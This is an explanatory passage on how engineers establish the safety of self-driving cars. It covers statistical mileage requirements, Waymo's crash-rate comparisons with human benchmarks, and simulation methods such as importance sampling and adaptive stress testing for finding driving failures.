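Mobileye's answer is to use one perception system with only cameras and another with lidar and radar. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each system misses one object in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same object one time in 100 million. But if the second system misses just 1% of the objects that the first one misses, perhaps because both struggle with the same unusual shape, the rate rises to one in a million. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the systems fail together,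 since the RSS proof does not provide that measurement.

Other road users can break the assumptions even if perception is perfect. RSS requires the car to evade a driver who behaves badly, but only if it can do so without violating its duties to anyone else. Manheim goes further and hopes that a car facing a head-on collision would swerve into a different car if that reduced the damage. The two standards conflict whenever the least harmful choice would put the self-driving car at fault.

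The assumptions are especially clear in the rules for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority on a residential street, and calculate that a car should be able to stop outside a 50-centimetre circle around someone standing in the road. On a fast road with a pavement, the car may assume that people stay on the pavement. They acknowledge that a car would drive far too defensively if it prepared for the worst possible road user behind every obstruction.

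Vague laws require similar decisions. Mobileye gives "drive according to road conditions" as an example of a rule that regulators would have to make precise. A formula needs a number, and a court may later decide that the number was wrong. Exceptions are harder still, because engineers cannot add one they have not thought of. Halder and colleagues call writing out every conflict in advance cumbersome and often intractable. Rulebooks remove the need to do this, but somebody still has to include and rank each rule.

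Excess caution is difficult to rule out by proof. A parked car keeps a safe distance, stays in its lane and never passes a school bus. Engineers could add a rule that the car must eventually get past the van:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,(\text{past the van})$$

This rule requires the car to pass within 60 seconds. No planner can guarantee that, because oncoming traffic might not leave a gap for an hour. Engineers would have to assume that a gap will appear, or let the car accept a smaller one after it has waited long enough.

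## What road mileage can and cannot show

A proof about driving holds only if its assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers are true. Engineers can avoid these assumptions by counting how often the car fails on real roads, but it must drive enough miles for the count to be reliable.

Suppose a failure has the same small chance λ in every mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving *n* miles without it is about $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when λ*n* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. A fleet that drives 3/λ miles without the failure has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below λ per mile. The 95% means that if the true rate were λ or higher, a clean run of that length would happen at most one time in 20, not that the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

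*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this to deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. If one death occurred along the way, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, or about 578 million if there were two.

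### Why an improvement takes longer to show

Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers is much harder, because the fleet has to drive until a fairly small difference stands out from chance. Kalra and Paddock use the approximation

$$n = \lambda_{\text{car}}\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_{\text{human}}-\lambda_{\text{car}}}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For deaths, the answer is over 11 billion miles. In that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. A count near 99 typically varies by about 10 through luck alone, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. Over a tenth of the distance the expected numbers would be 12 and 10, which nobody could tell apart.

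| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance rises to 215 billion miles for a 5% reduction in deaths, and it shrinks just as quickly when the reduction is large. A car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about an 87% chance of passing within 578 million miles, since it could have up to two deaths and still pass.

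### One kind of failure

Engineers can also apply the zero-failure rule to a single mistake, such as driving past a stopped school bus. To show that it happens less than once in 10 million miles, they need 30 million miles without it. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave for Waymo in October 2025, that would have taken 15 weeks. Waymo's driverless total in its five main areas rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or 3.9 million a week, so the same test would now take under eight weeks. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company hopes to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000. If each car drives as far as it does now, the larger fleet would take about a week and a half to cover 30 million miles.

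The result is weaker than it sounds, because a failure that is rare per mile can still happen often across a large fleet. At 3.9 million miles a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million miles happens about 20 times a year. With five times as many cars, it would happen about 100 times a year. A larger fleet can demonstrate a given failure rate sooner, but it also has more failures at that rate.

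The same miles can test for many kinds of failure at once, but each test has a 5% chance of error. If 100 kinds of failure all occurred at exactly the rate the engineers wanted to rule out, about five would pass by luck. The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A collision is hard to miss, but an illegal pass around a school bus can go unnoticed, and kinds of failure that nobody has thought of may not be counted.

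### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on any driverless fleet is the comparison that Waymo publishes. It counts crashes through June 2026 regardless of fault, and estimates how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
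| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they allow for luck but not for a wrong benchmark.)

Detecting differences this large doesn't take billions of miles. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67, fewer than two million miles would usually be enough to show that the cars have fewer. Kalra and Paddock's most discouraging figures apply to deaths and to small improvements.

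The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and sorts the crashes into 11 types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than among human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and no crash type was significantly more common. Suspected serious injuries were 85% lower, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

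Most of these researchers work for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own study. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had had no company name or expensive sensors. They counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles of driverless Waymo travel, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

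The judgement is subjective, but the true rates would be equal only if the coders had missed more than two-thirds of the reportable crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate is lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would typically have about two crashes in that distance.

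Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the general driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, so better cars explain little of the difference.

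### What about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful test. Its category for serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, though the count may omit crashes for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless or supervised Level 4 car in the federal reports they studied, which end in 2024.

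At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet that drove that distance without a death would still fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. It would pass if compared with drivers in 2022, when Americans had 42,795 road deaths in 3.2 trillion miles, because that higher rate lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) cites Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go roughly 200 million miles between deaths. A fleet would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that it matches them.

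National rates are also a poor match for Waymo's driving because they include freeways and country roads. Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

### Compared with whom, and where?

Crash risk varies by city. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its cars in San Francisco have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. Waymo calculates each benchmark from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the area, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. IIHS used whole urban areas without that weighting. This probably explains part of the gap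 between the 35% reduction IIHS found in San Francisco and Waymo's 90%, although the two also count different kinds of crash.

Location does not account for every difference in crash risk. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo has no data on human mileage by time of day, so it cannot adjust for this. The adjustment might make Waymo look better or worse compared with human drivers, depending on when its cars drive most. Waymo can also keep its cars away from floods, while some people drive through them.

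Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are chosen. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with professional drivers. Waymo's driverless pilot had 14.1 crashes of any severity per million miles. Uber's drivers had 15.5, while ride-hail data from Cruise's reports gave 36.2 or 50.5. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 9% to 72% lower, depending on the dataset. That rate was itself uncertain because the pilot had covered only about a million miles.

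Under-reporting makes human drivers look safer in comparison with self-driving cars. Companies have had to report trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, while people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this, and its cars have 82% fewer such crashes than the adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

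Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all its miles were empty and every injury crash happened in the other half. The injury crash rate with passengers aboard would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the benchmark. Crashes that set off an airbag are a better check, because airbags deploy in a Waymo car whether or not anyone is inside. Those crashes are also down by 82%.

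Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) want more independent evaluation, since much of the data comes from Waymo. IIHS partly met that demand by judging the crashes itself, but it still relied on Waymo's mileage and on companies' descriptions of what happened. A large hidden error seems unlikely, because companies are legally required to report injury crashes and injured people have reasons to complain. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. If a Waymo car stops in a bad place and two other drivers collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it doesn't address California's concerns about freeway construction zones.

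### Companies that do not publish their miles

Teoh and colleagues judged that 10 of Zoox's crashes were serious enough to report to the police. Nobody can turn that count into a crash rate without knowing how far the cars had driven. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS calls the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the figure may include miles with a human supervisor. Even if all 10 million miles had been driverless and a particular kind of failure had never occurred, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that this failure happens less than once per 3.3 million miles on average.

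Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without knowing mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. If one type makes up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet avoids that type better, relative to human drivers, than it avoids crashes in general. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more crashes. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up 17% of injury crashes for human drivers and 48% for its own cars, although the number of them falls by almost half. Their share is larger because Waymo has reduced other types even more. In most of Waymo's front-to-rear collisions, another vehicle hits its car from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

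### Few crashes, many violations

Waymo's 12 known citations for illegally passing school buses in autumn 2025 came within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Its cars were therefore passing school buses illegally at least as often as they have injury crashes. The crash rate includes none of these 12 violations because no car hit anyone.

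The crash rate would barely change even if such violations were quite dangerous. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. Twelve passes would add 0.012 expected injuries over a distance in which Waymo's cars would normally have about ten injury crashes. A policy can be very good at avoiding collisions and still have a bad rule for school buses. A crash rate that combines every street and hour mostly reflects the situations cars meet most often.

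Miles are also the wrong unit for this kind of mistake, because a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. If Waymo's cars met one every 10,000 miles, they would have met about 1,400 during those seven weeks and illegally passed nearly 1% of them. Human drivers might do worse. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses each group met, which mileage doesn't show.

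Counting encounters also gives engineers a more useful test. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one bus in 1,000, they need 3,000 encounters without a violation. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, that again takes 30 million miles of ordinary driving.

### Which software drove the miles?

The 271 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo says it combines them because smaller groups of miles give less certain results, and that researchers have long pooled data from different versions of technologies such as automatic braking. Pooling makes sense for measuring how much good the service has done so far, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to release a new update.

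Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes and stayed in use for two weeks. At the current weekly mileage, it would add about five crashes to the 183 and raise the rate over all miles from 0.67 to 0.69 per million. If the update instead made crashes with serious injuries ten times as common, the chance that none happened in those two weeks would be 42%.

Comparing successive data releases gives a rough picture of more recent driving. Waymo's figures imply a total of three crashes with serious injury or death by the end of March 2026 and the same total by the end of June, so there were apparently none in between. Human drivers would have had about eight in those three months. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo's rate for the period was probably below 40% of the human rate, unless later corrections to the data change the counts. This is good evidence about Waymo's driving in the spring,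 but the recall for freeway construction zones had changed the software by the end of June.

Miles driven by an earlier version are still some evidence about a new one, because the two versions are similar and many of the same engineers test both. How much those miles should count depends on what has changed. An update that affects only how cars park probably leaves most of the evidence intact. But 100 million miles driven before the August 2025 update to prediction gave no warning of how the updated software would behave near a school bus.

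### Near misses and minor bumps

Serious crashes are rare, so engineers who need results sooner can count more common events that might predict them, such as near misses, hard braking or minor collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in event rates for the two lowest of four severity classes. Waymo used those rates to track whether its software was improving.

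A leading measure of this kind predicts serious crashes only if its ratio to those crashes stays roughly constant. The ratio from human driving did not hold in Waymo's later data. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash that causes a serious injury or death. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been that severe, but three were. The measure therefore overestimated Waymo's serious crashes, though it would underestimate them for a policy that rarely bumps into anything but occasionally makes a terrible mistake at high speed.

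The mix of minor crashes matters as well. Teoh and colleagues judged that 83% of head-on crashes in the company reports were possibly serious enough to report to the police, compared with 7% of crashes while backing. An update that prevented 50 scrapes in car parks but caused five head-on crashes would still reduce the total number of contacts by 45.

Counting near misses by short time-to-collision can also overstate a driving policy's safety, because many training objectives already penalise it. A policy trained on one of these objectives will tend to score well on that measure, whether or not it has become safer in ways the measure leaves out. Near misses are more informative when engineers choose a definition that played no part in training and check it against later crashes.

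Illegally passing a stopped school bus is a failure even if no one is hurt, so engineers do not need to know how many violations lead to an injury. But ordinary driving does not provide as many encounters with stopped buses as they need.

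## Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can put a car in front of a stopped school bus as many times as they like. They can also let an algorithm choose what the bus, the children and the other drivers do, and focus the tests on situations the car handles badly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for doing this. These methods treat the driving software as a black box, running it and recording what happens without analysing how it works, so they can test even a very large neural network.

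A disturbance is anything in the simulation that the car does not control, such as an oncoming driver speeding up. Let *x* be the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, and let *p*(*x*) be how likely that sequence is on real roads. Given a requirement, such as not hitting anyone, engineers can set an algorithm three different tasks:

| Task | What the algorithm looks for |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any *x* that makes the car break the requirement |
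| Most-likely failure | The *x* with the highest *p*(*x*) among those that make the car break it |
| Failure probability | The total probability of every *x* that makes the car break it |

Falsification is the easiest task, but its results are hard to act on. Anthony Corso, the survey's lead author, says in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that in a city "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". A lorry falling off a bridge onto the car would violate the requirement, but nobody would delay a release because of it.

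The most likely failure is a better guide to what engineers should fix first, but it may be only a small part of the total risk. Suppose the most likely way to crash while passing a stopped van has a one in ten million chance of happening, and 5,000 other ways each have a one in a billion chance. Together, the others are 50 times as likely as the first. Only the failure probability includes them all. Of the nine available tools that Corso's team compared, one estimated the failure probability, one looked for the most likely failure, and seven offered only falsification.

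### A billion runs

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability *P* is to simulate scenarios as often as they occur on real roads and count the failures. In *N* runs, the expected number of failures is *PN*, and luck typically moves the count by about the square root of that. The relative error is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{PN}}{PN} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{PN}}$$

Engineers need about 100 failures to estimate the car's failure rate with an error of 10%. If the car fails once in ten million runs, that takes a billion runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, a thousand computers would need almost four months, and the engineers would have to start again after the next software update.

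### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling gets the same answer from far fewer runs. Engineers simulate dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur, then give each resulting failure less weight to compensate. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of *x* in the altered simulator, and **1**(*x*) is 1 when the car fails and 0 otherwise, then

$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(x)$$

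The two sums are equal because *q*(*x*) cancels. The right-hand sum is an average over runs of the altered simulator, with each failure weighted by the likelihood ratio, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

Suppose a car passing the van crashes only if a person steps into the gap, which happens once in 1,000 passes, and the oncoming driver also speeds up, which happens once in 10,000. If the two events are independent, the car crashes once in ten million passes. The engineers alter the simulator so that each event happens in one run out of ten. Now one run in 100 ends in a crash, and the likelihood ratio for each crash is

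$$\frac{1/1{,}000 \times 1/10{,}000}{1/10 \times 1/10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

In 10,000 runs there will be about 100 crashes, which together count as 0.001 of a crash. Dividing that total by 10,000 runs gives a crash rate of one in ten million, again with an error of about 10%, but with 100,000 times fewer runs.

If the engineers made both events happen every time, a single run would give the exact answer. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal altered simulator produces only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. To build it, engineers would already need to know every failure and the probability they are trying to estimate, so algorithms approximate it from the failures they have found so far.

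This method can give a badly wrong estimate if the engineers have missed a kind of failure. Suppose the car also crashes when a cyclist overtakes it at the wrong moment, which is another one-in-ten-million event, so the true probability of a crash is two in ten million. The engineers don't know about this failure, and their altered simulator produces that cyclist 100 times less often than real traffic does. A batch of 10,000 runs then has a one in 100,000 chance of including the cyclist. Almost every batch will give an estimate of one in ten million, half the true figure, based on 100 crashes and with a reassuringly small margin of error. The method is still correct on average, but only because the rare batch that includes the cyclist gives an estimate of about 1%, which is far too high.

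Corso and colleagues describe precautions that limit the error, such as watching for very large likelihood ratios and combining the estimate with one from ordinary random runs. But 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly not include the cyclist either. The estimate also depends on *p*(*x*), which comes from traffic data or expert judgement. If oncoming drivers speed up ten times as often as the engineers assumed, a crash that requires this is ten times as likely as they calculated.

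### Adaptive stress testing

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method for finding the likeliest failure, which researchers first applied to a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. It uses reinforcement learning, but the learner controls the disturbances instead of the vehicle. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the parts are:

| Part | At the crossing |
|---|---|
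| State | Where the car and the pedestrian are, and how fast each is moving |
| Action | The next disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed |
| Reward | More for likely disturbances, with a penalty if the run ends without a crash |
| Output | The likeliest sequence of disturbances found that ends in a crash |

At each time step, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car has crashed}\\ -\lambda & \text{if time has run out without a crash}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

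where $x_t$ is the disturbance and $s_t$ the state. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a crash, the one with the highest total reward is also the likeliest.

Suppose the pedestrian takes five steps, and an ordinary step has a probability of 0.5. The car will hit the pedestrian after one wild lunge, with a probability of one in 10,000, or after three slightly hasty steps, each with a probability of one in 20. The sequence with the lunge scores −12.0 and the one with the hasty steps scores −10.4, so the hasty sequence is five times as likely. The hasty steps are therefore the more urgent problem, though engineers might well think of testing the lunge instead. The penalty λ also has to be above about 7. An ordinary crossing scores −3.5 before the penalty, so with a smaller λ the learner gets its best score by letting the pedestrian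 cross safely.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search and did so more efficiently. That version needed a new training run for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer changed the learner to remove this requirement in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), using a car meeting a pedestrian as their example.

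### Dense reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also produce the altered traffic for importance sampling. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to do this. Almost all moments of driving have nothing to do with a crash, so a learner that trains on all of them gets very little useful information. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the moments in which a crash was not close to happening, joined up the rest, and trained only on those.

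The first test of the dense method was the simpler task of causing crashes. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the self-driving car, choosing one of 33 actions for each vehicle every tenth of a second. The dense method discarded 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress.

When the simulation is used to measure a crash rate, the vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network gives one of them some probability of making a hostile move, such as cutting in. The likelihood ratio for a run is the product of the ratios for its time steps. Each step where the network does not intervene contributes a factor of 1, so the ratio stays manageable even on long drives.

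The test car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on Mcity, an urban track at the University of Michigan. The car and road were real, but the other vehicles existed only in a simulator connected to the car, so it could crash into them without damage. These are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

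| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

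On the 400-metre simulated highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from one in 6.3 million tests to one in 310. The speed-up in estimating the crash rate was only a tenth of that, because the crashes had very different likelihood ratios, so a few of them could change the estimate a lot.

The researchers also ran into another form of the problem with the unseen cyclist. When they let the traffic generate its own training data, crashes became more common as training went on, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They solved this by using a separate, fixed policy to generate the data.

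The simulation results are convincing because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic, and the weighted crash rates matched the rates from those tests for each type of crash. Nobody can do that check on a test track. An estimate from 156 drives needs at least about 25 crashes to reach that precision, which is enough to measure the common types but could easily miss a rare type with a large likelihood ratio. The study varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so a fault involving rain or a police officer's hand signals would not affect the estimate.

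### Crashes that no driver could avoid

If an algorithm is rewarded for every crash, the easiest way to earn the reward is to swerve another vehicle into the car from a metre away. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported that adaptive stress testing tended to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

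Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, check every crash against a reference driver. They replay the other vehicle's exact movements, but replace the self-driving car's speed control with a model of a careful and competent human driver, based on a United Nations regulation. The crash counts against the car only if the model avoids it. They compared their generator, CARS, with three others:

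| Generator | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Time with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The attacking vehicle's motion counts as implausible if it exceeds set physical limits on acceleration, braking, cornering or jerk. Engineers who worked through STRIVE's crashes would spend more than nine-tenths of their time on crashes that the reference driver would also have had.

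CARS picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and keeps checking whether another has become more threatening. It generates that vehicle's movements with a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible result. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to cause more conflicts. SafeSim also uses a diffusion model, so using one does not guarantee good scenarios. The CARS model combines eight possible patterns of movement at each step. When the researchers reduced this to one, the share of avoidable crashes fell to 45.2% and implausible motion rose to 27.4%.

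The result also depends on which model of a careful driver is used. A Japanese model avoided 79.7% of the crashes that CARS generated, and a model based on RSS avoided 97.1%. All three models avoided 73.8% and none avoided 2.2%, so the outcome differs between models for about a quarter of the crashes. At German roundabouts, the main reference driver avoided only 57.5%. These models can brake but not steer, which is a serious limitation at a roundabout. The study also did not include pedestrians or cyclists.

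Comparing a car with the reference driver might also fail to show that the car was already going too fast. If both start at the same speed, and that speed is too high for a street full of parked cars, neither can stop in time and the crash counts as unavoidable. In the case of the child in Santa Monica, NHTSA asked whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

Engineers should not apply this filter when they estimate a crash rate to compare with human drivers. Human crash statistics include collisions that the driver could not have avoided, so leaving such collisions out of the self-driving car's rate would make the car look too safe.

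### Two hundred crashes, twelve patterns

Suppose a search finds 500 crashes. If the car brakes too late whenever a vehicle cuts in from the left, all 500 could be slight variations of the same failure, so a higher crash count would not mean the search was more thorough.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) deals with both unfair crashes and duplicates. It tests two driving policies in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, with one other vehicle on a two-lane road. Temporal-logic rules discard a crash if the other vehicle cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance. In the first stage, reinforcement learning trains the other vehicle to cause crashes that pass these rules. In the second, a genetic algorithm (which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates) changes the starting positions, speeds and lanes, while the other vehicle repeats moves that previously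 caused a crash.

In 4,000 runs, the two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone found in the same number. An earlier reinforcement learner, rewarded for any crash, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed all the vehicle's moves in advance, so a poor reward cancelled out the advantage of reacting to the car.

To remove duplicates, the researchers compared the two vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps before each crash. About 200 distinct failures remained for each policy. They then turned each failure into a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collision", and grouped sequences that differed by only a few events, which left about 12 patterns. In many of them the tested car was plainly at fault, such as when it changed lanes into a vehicle beside it or failed to brake for one that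 was slowing down.

The count of twelve faults is approximate, because it depends on how similar two sequences must be to be grouped together, a threshold the researchers set using about 100 examples they had sorted by hand. Their safe distance also allows the attacking vehicle to drive close to the car. It assumes that the car reacts in 0.2 seconds, so with both vehicles at 25 metres per second (56 mph), a gap of 10 metres is enough. A person who takes a second to react would need 30 metres. A human driver therefore could not have avoided some of the "valid" failures. This standard is reasonable if engineers expect more from a computer, but it differs from that of Xiao and colleagues.

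### Failures without a crash

A search that only looks for collisions will miss a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and a car that stops and never moves again. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software in version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo with three test oracles, which detect collisions, cars that stay still for too long, and cars that fail to reach their destination or to complete an emergency stop or pullover.

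The researchers read Apollo's code to find which driving situations it distinguishes, such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights, and how it switches between them. They combined 30 of these transitions with 32 ways for another vehicle to behave, and used a genetic algorithm to vary the resulting scenarios. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they grouped into 156 cases and traced by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

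At least 407 of the 520 failures involved no collision. In one, the car never left a stop sign. Apollo makes a car stop by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and removes the wall only while the software classifies the situation as a stop sign. Here the car planned a new route after its nose had crossed the stop line, so the software classified the situation as ordinary lane following and left the wall in place. In another case, the car could not change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart on the map and the software allowed at most 3.8 metres.

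In one of the collisions, the car reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and needed only 6.5 metres to stop at full braking. It hit the vehicle anyway because the part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking. Testing the brakes or perception alone would not have revealed this problem.

Waiting too long is a harder failure to search for than crashing. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. One crash is enough to show that a safety property was violated, but no finite run can prove that a car would have waited behind a van forever, since it might have left a second after the run ended. Kim and colleagues get around this by setting a time limit.

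Illegal behaviour is a further problem, because a search works best when it can measure how close each run came to failure. The distance between two vehicles shrinks gradually before a collision, so an algorithm can keep the disturbances that shrink it. If the only result is whether the car passed the bus, and the car stops correctly in the first 10,000 runs, all of those runs score the same. Engineers would need a finer measure, such as how long the car stayed stopped or how close the planner came to choosing to go.

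### Scenarios from language models and crash reports

Most of these searches adjust the speeds and positions in a scene someone has already described, but a language model can write new scenes. For instance, ChatScene turns an English description into a program that runs in the CARLA simulator, while LLM-Attacker uses several language models to choose which vehicle should cause trouble and how. Do and colleagues argue that such models contain general knowledge about dangerous traffic but not about a particular policy's weaknesses. Their system, SPHINX, starts from a diagnosis of the policy's failures. It rejects scenarios that won't run in the simulator, involve physically impossible movements, or make a crash unavoidable because other traffic breaks the rules.

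Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 records of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA. They kept the 235 that had a written account and involved only vehicles going straight or turning, since their simulator could not easily reproduce other movements. They sorted these into 20 groups and had a language model, GPT-5.2, write one scenario for each. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios had the intended road type and vehicle movements, and correctly included or left out roadworks.

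The tested policy was a simple formula for following other vehicles, run in the MetaDrive simulator. Four of the scenarios led to a collision straight away, and all four included roadworks, though the language model had added them to one scenario by mistake. The car often hit the cones, which it handled less well than larger obstacles. It also had side collisions, and sometimes braked and wavered when the other vehicle was still far away. Only nine of the 235 real crashes involved roadworks, so a sample that followed the frequencies in the records would probably have included one such scenario or none.

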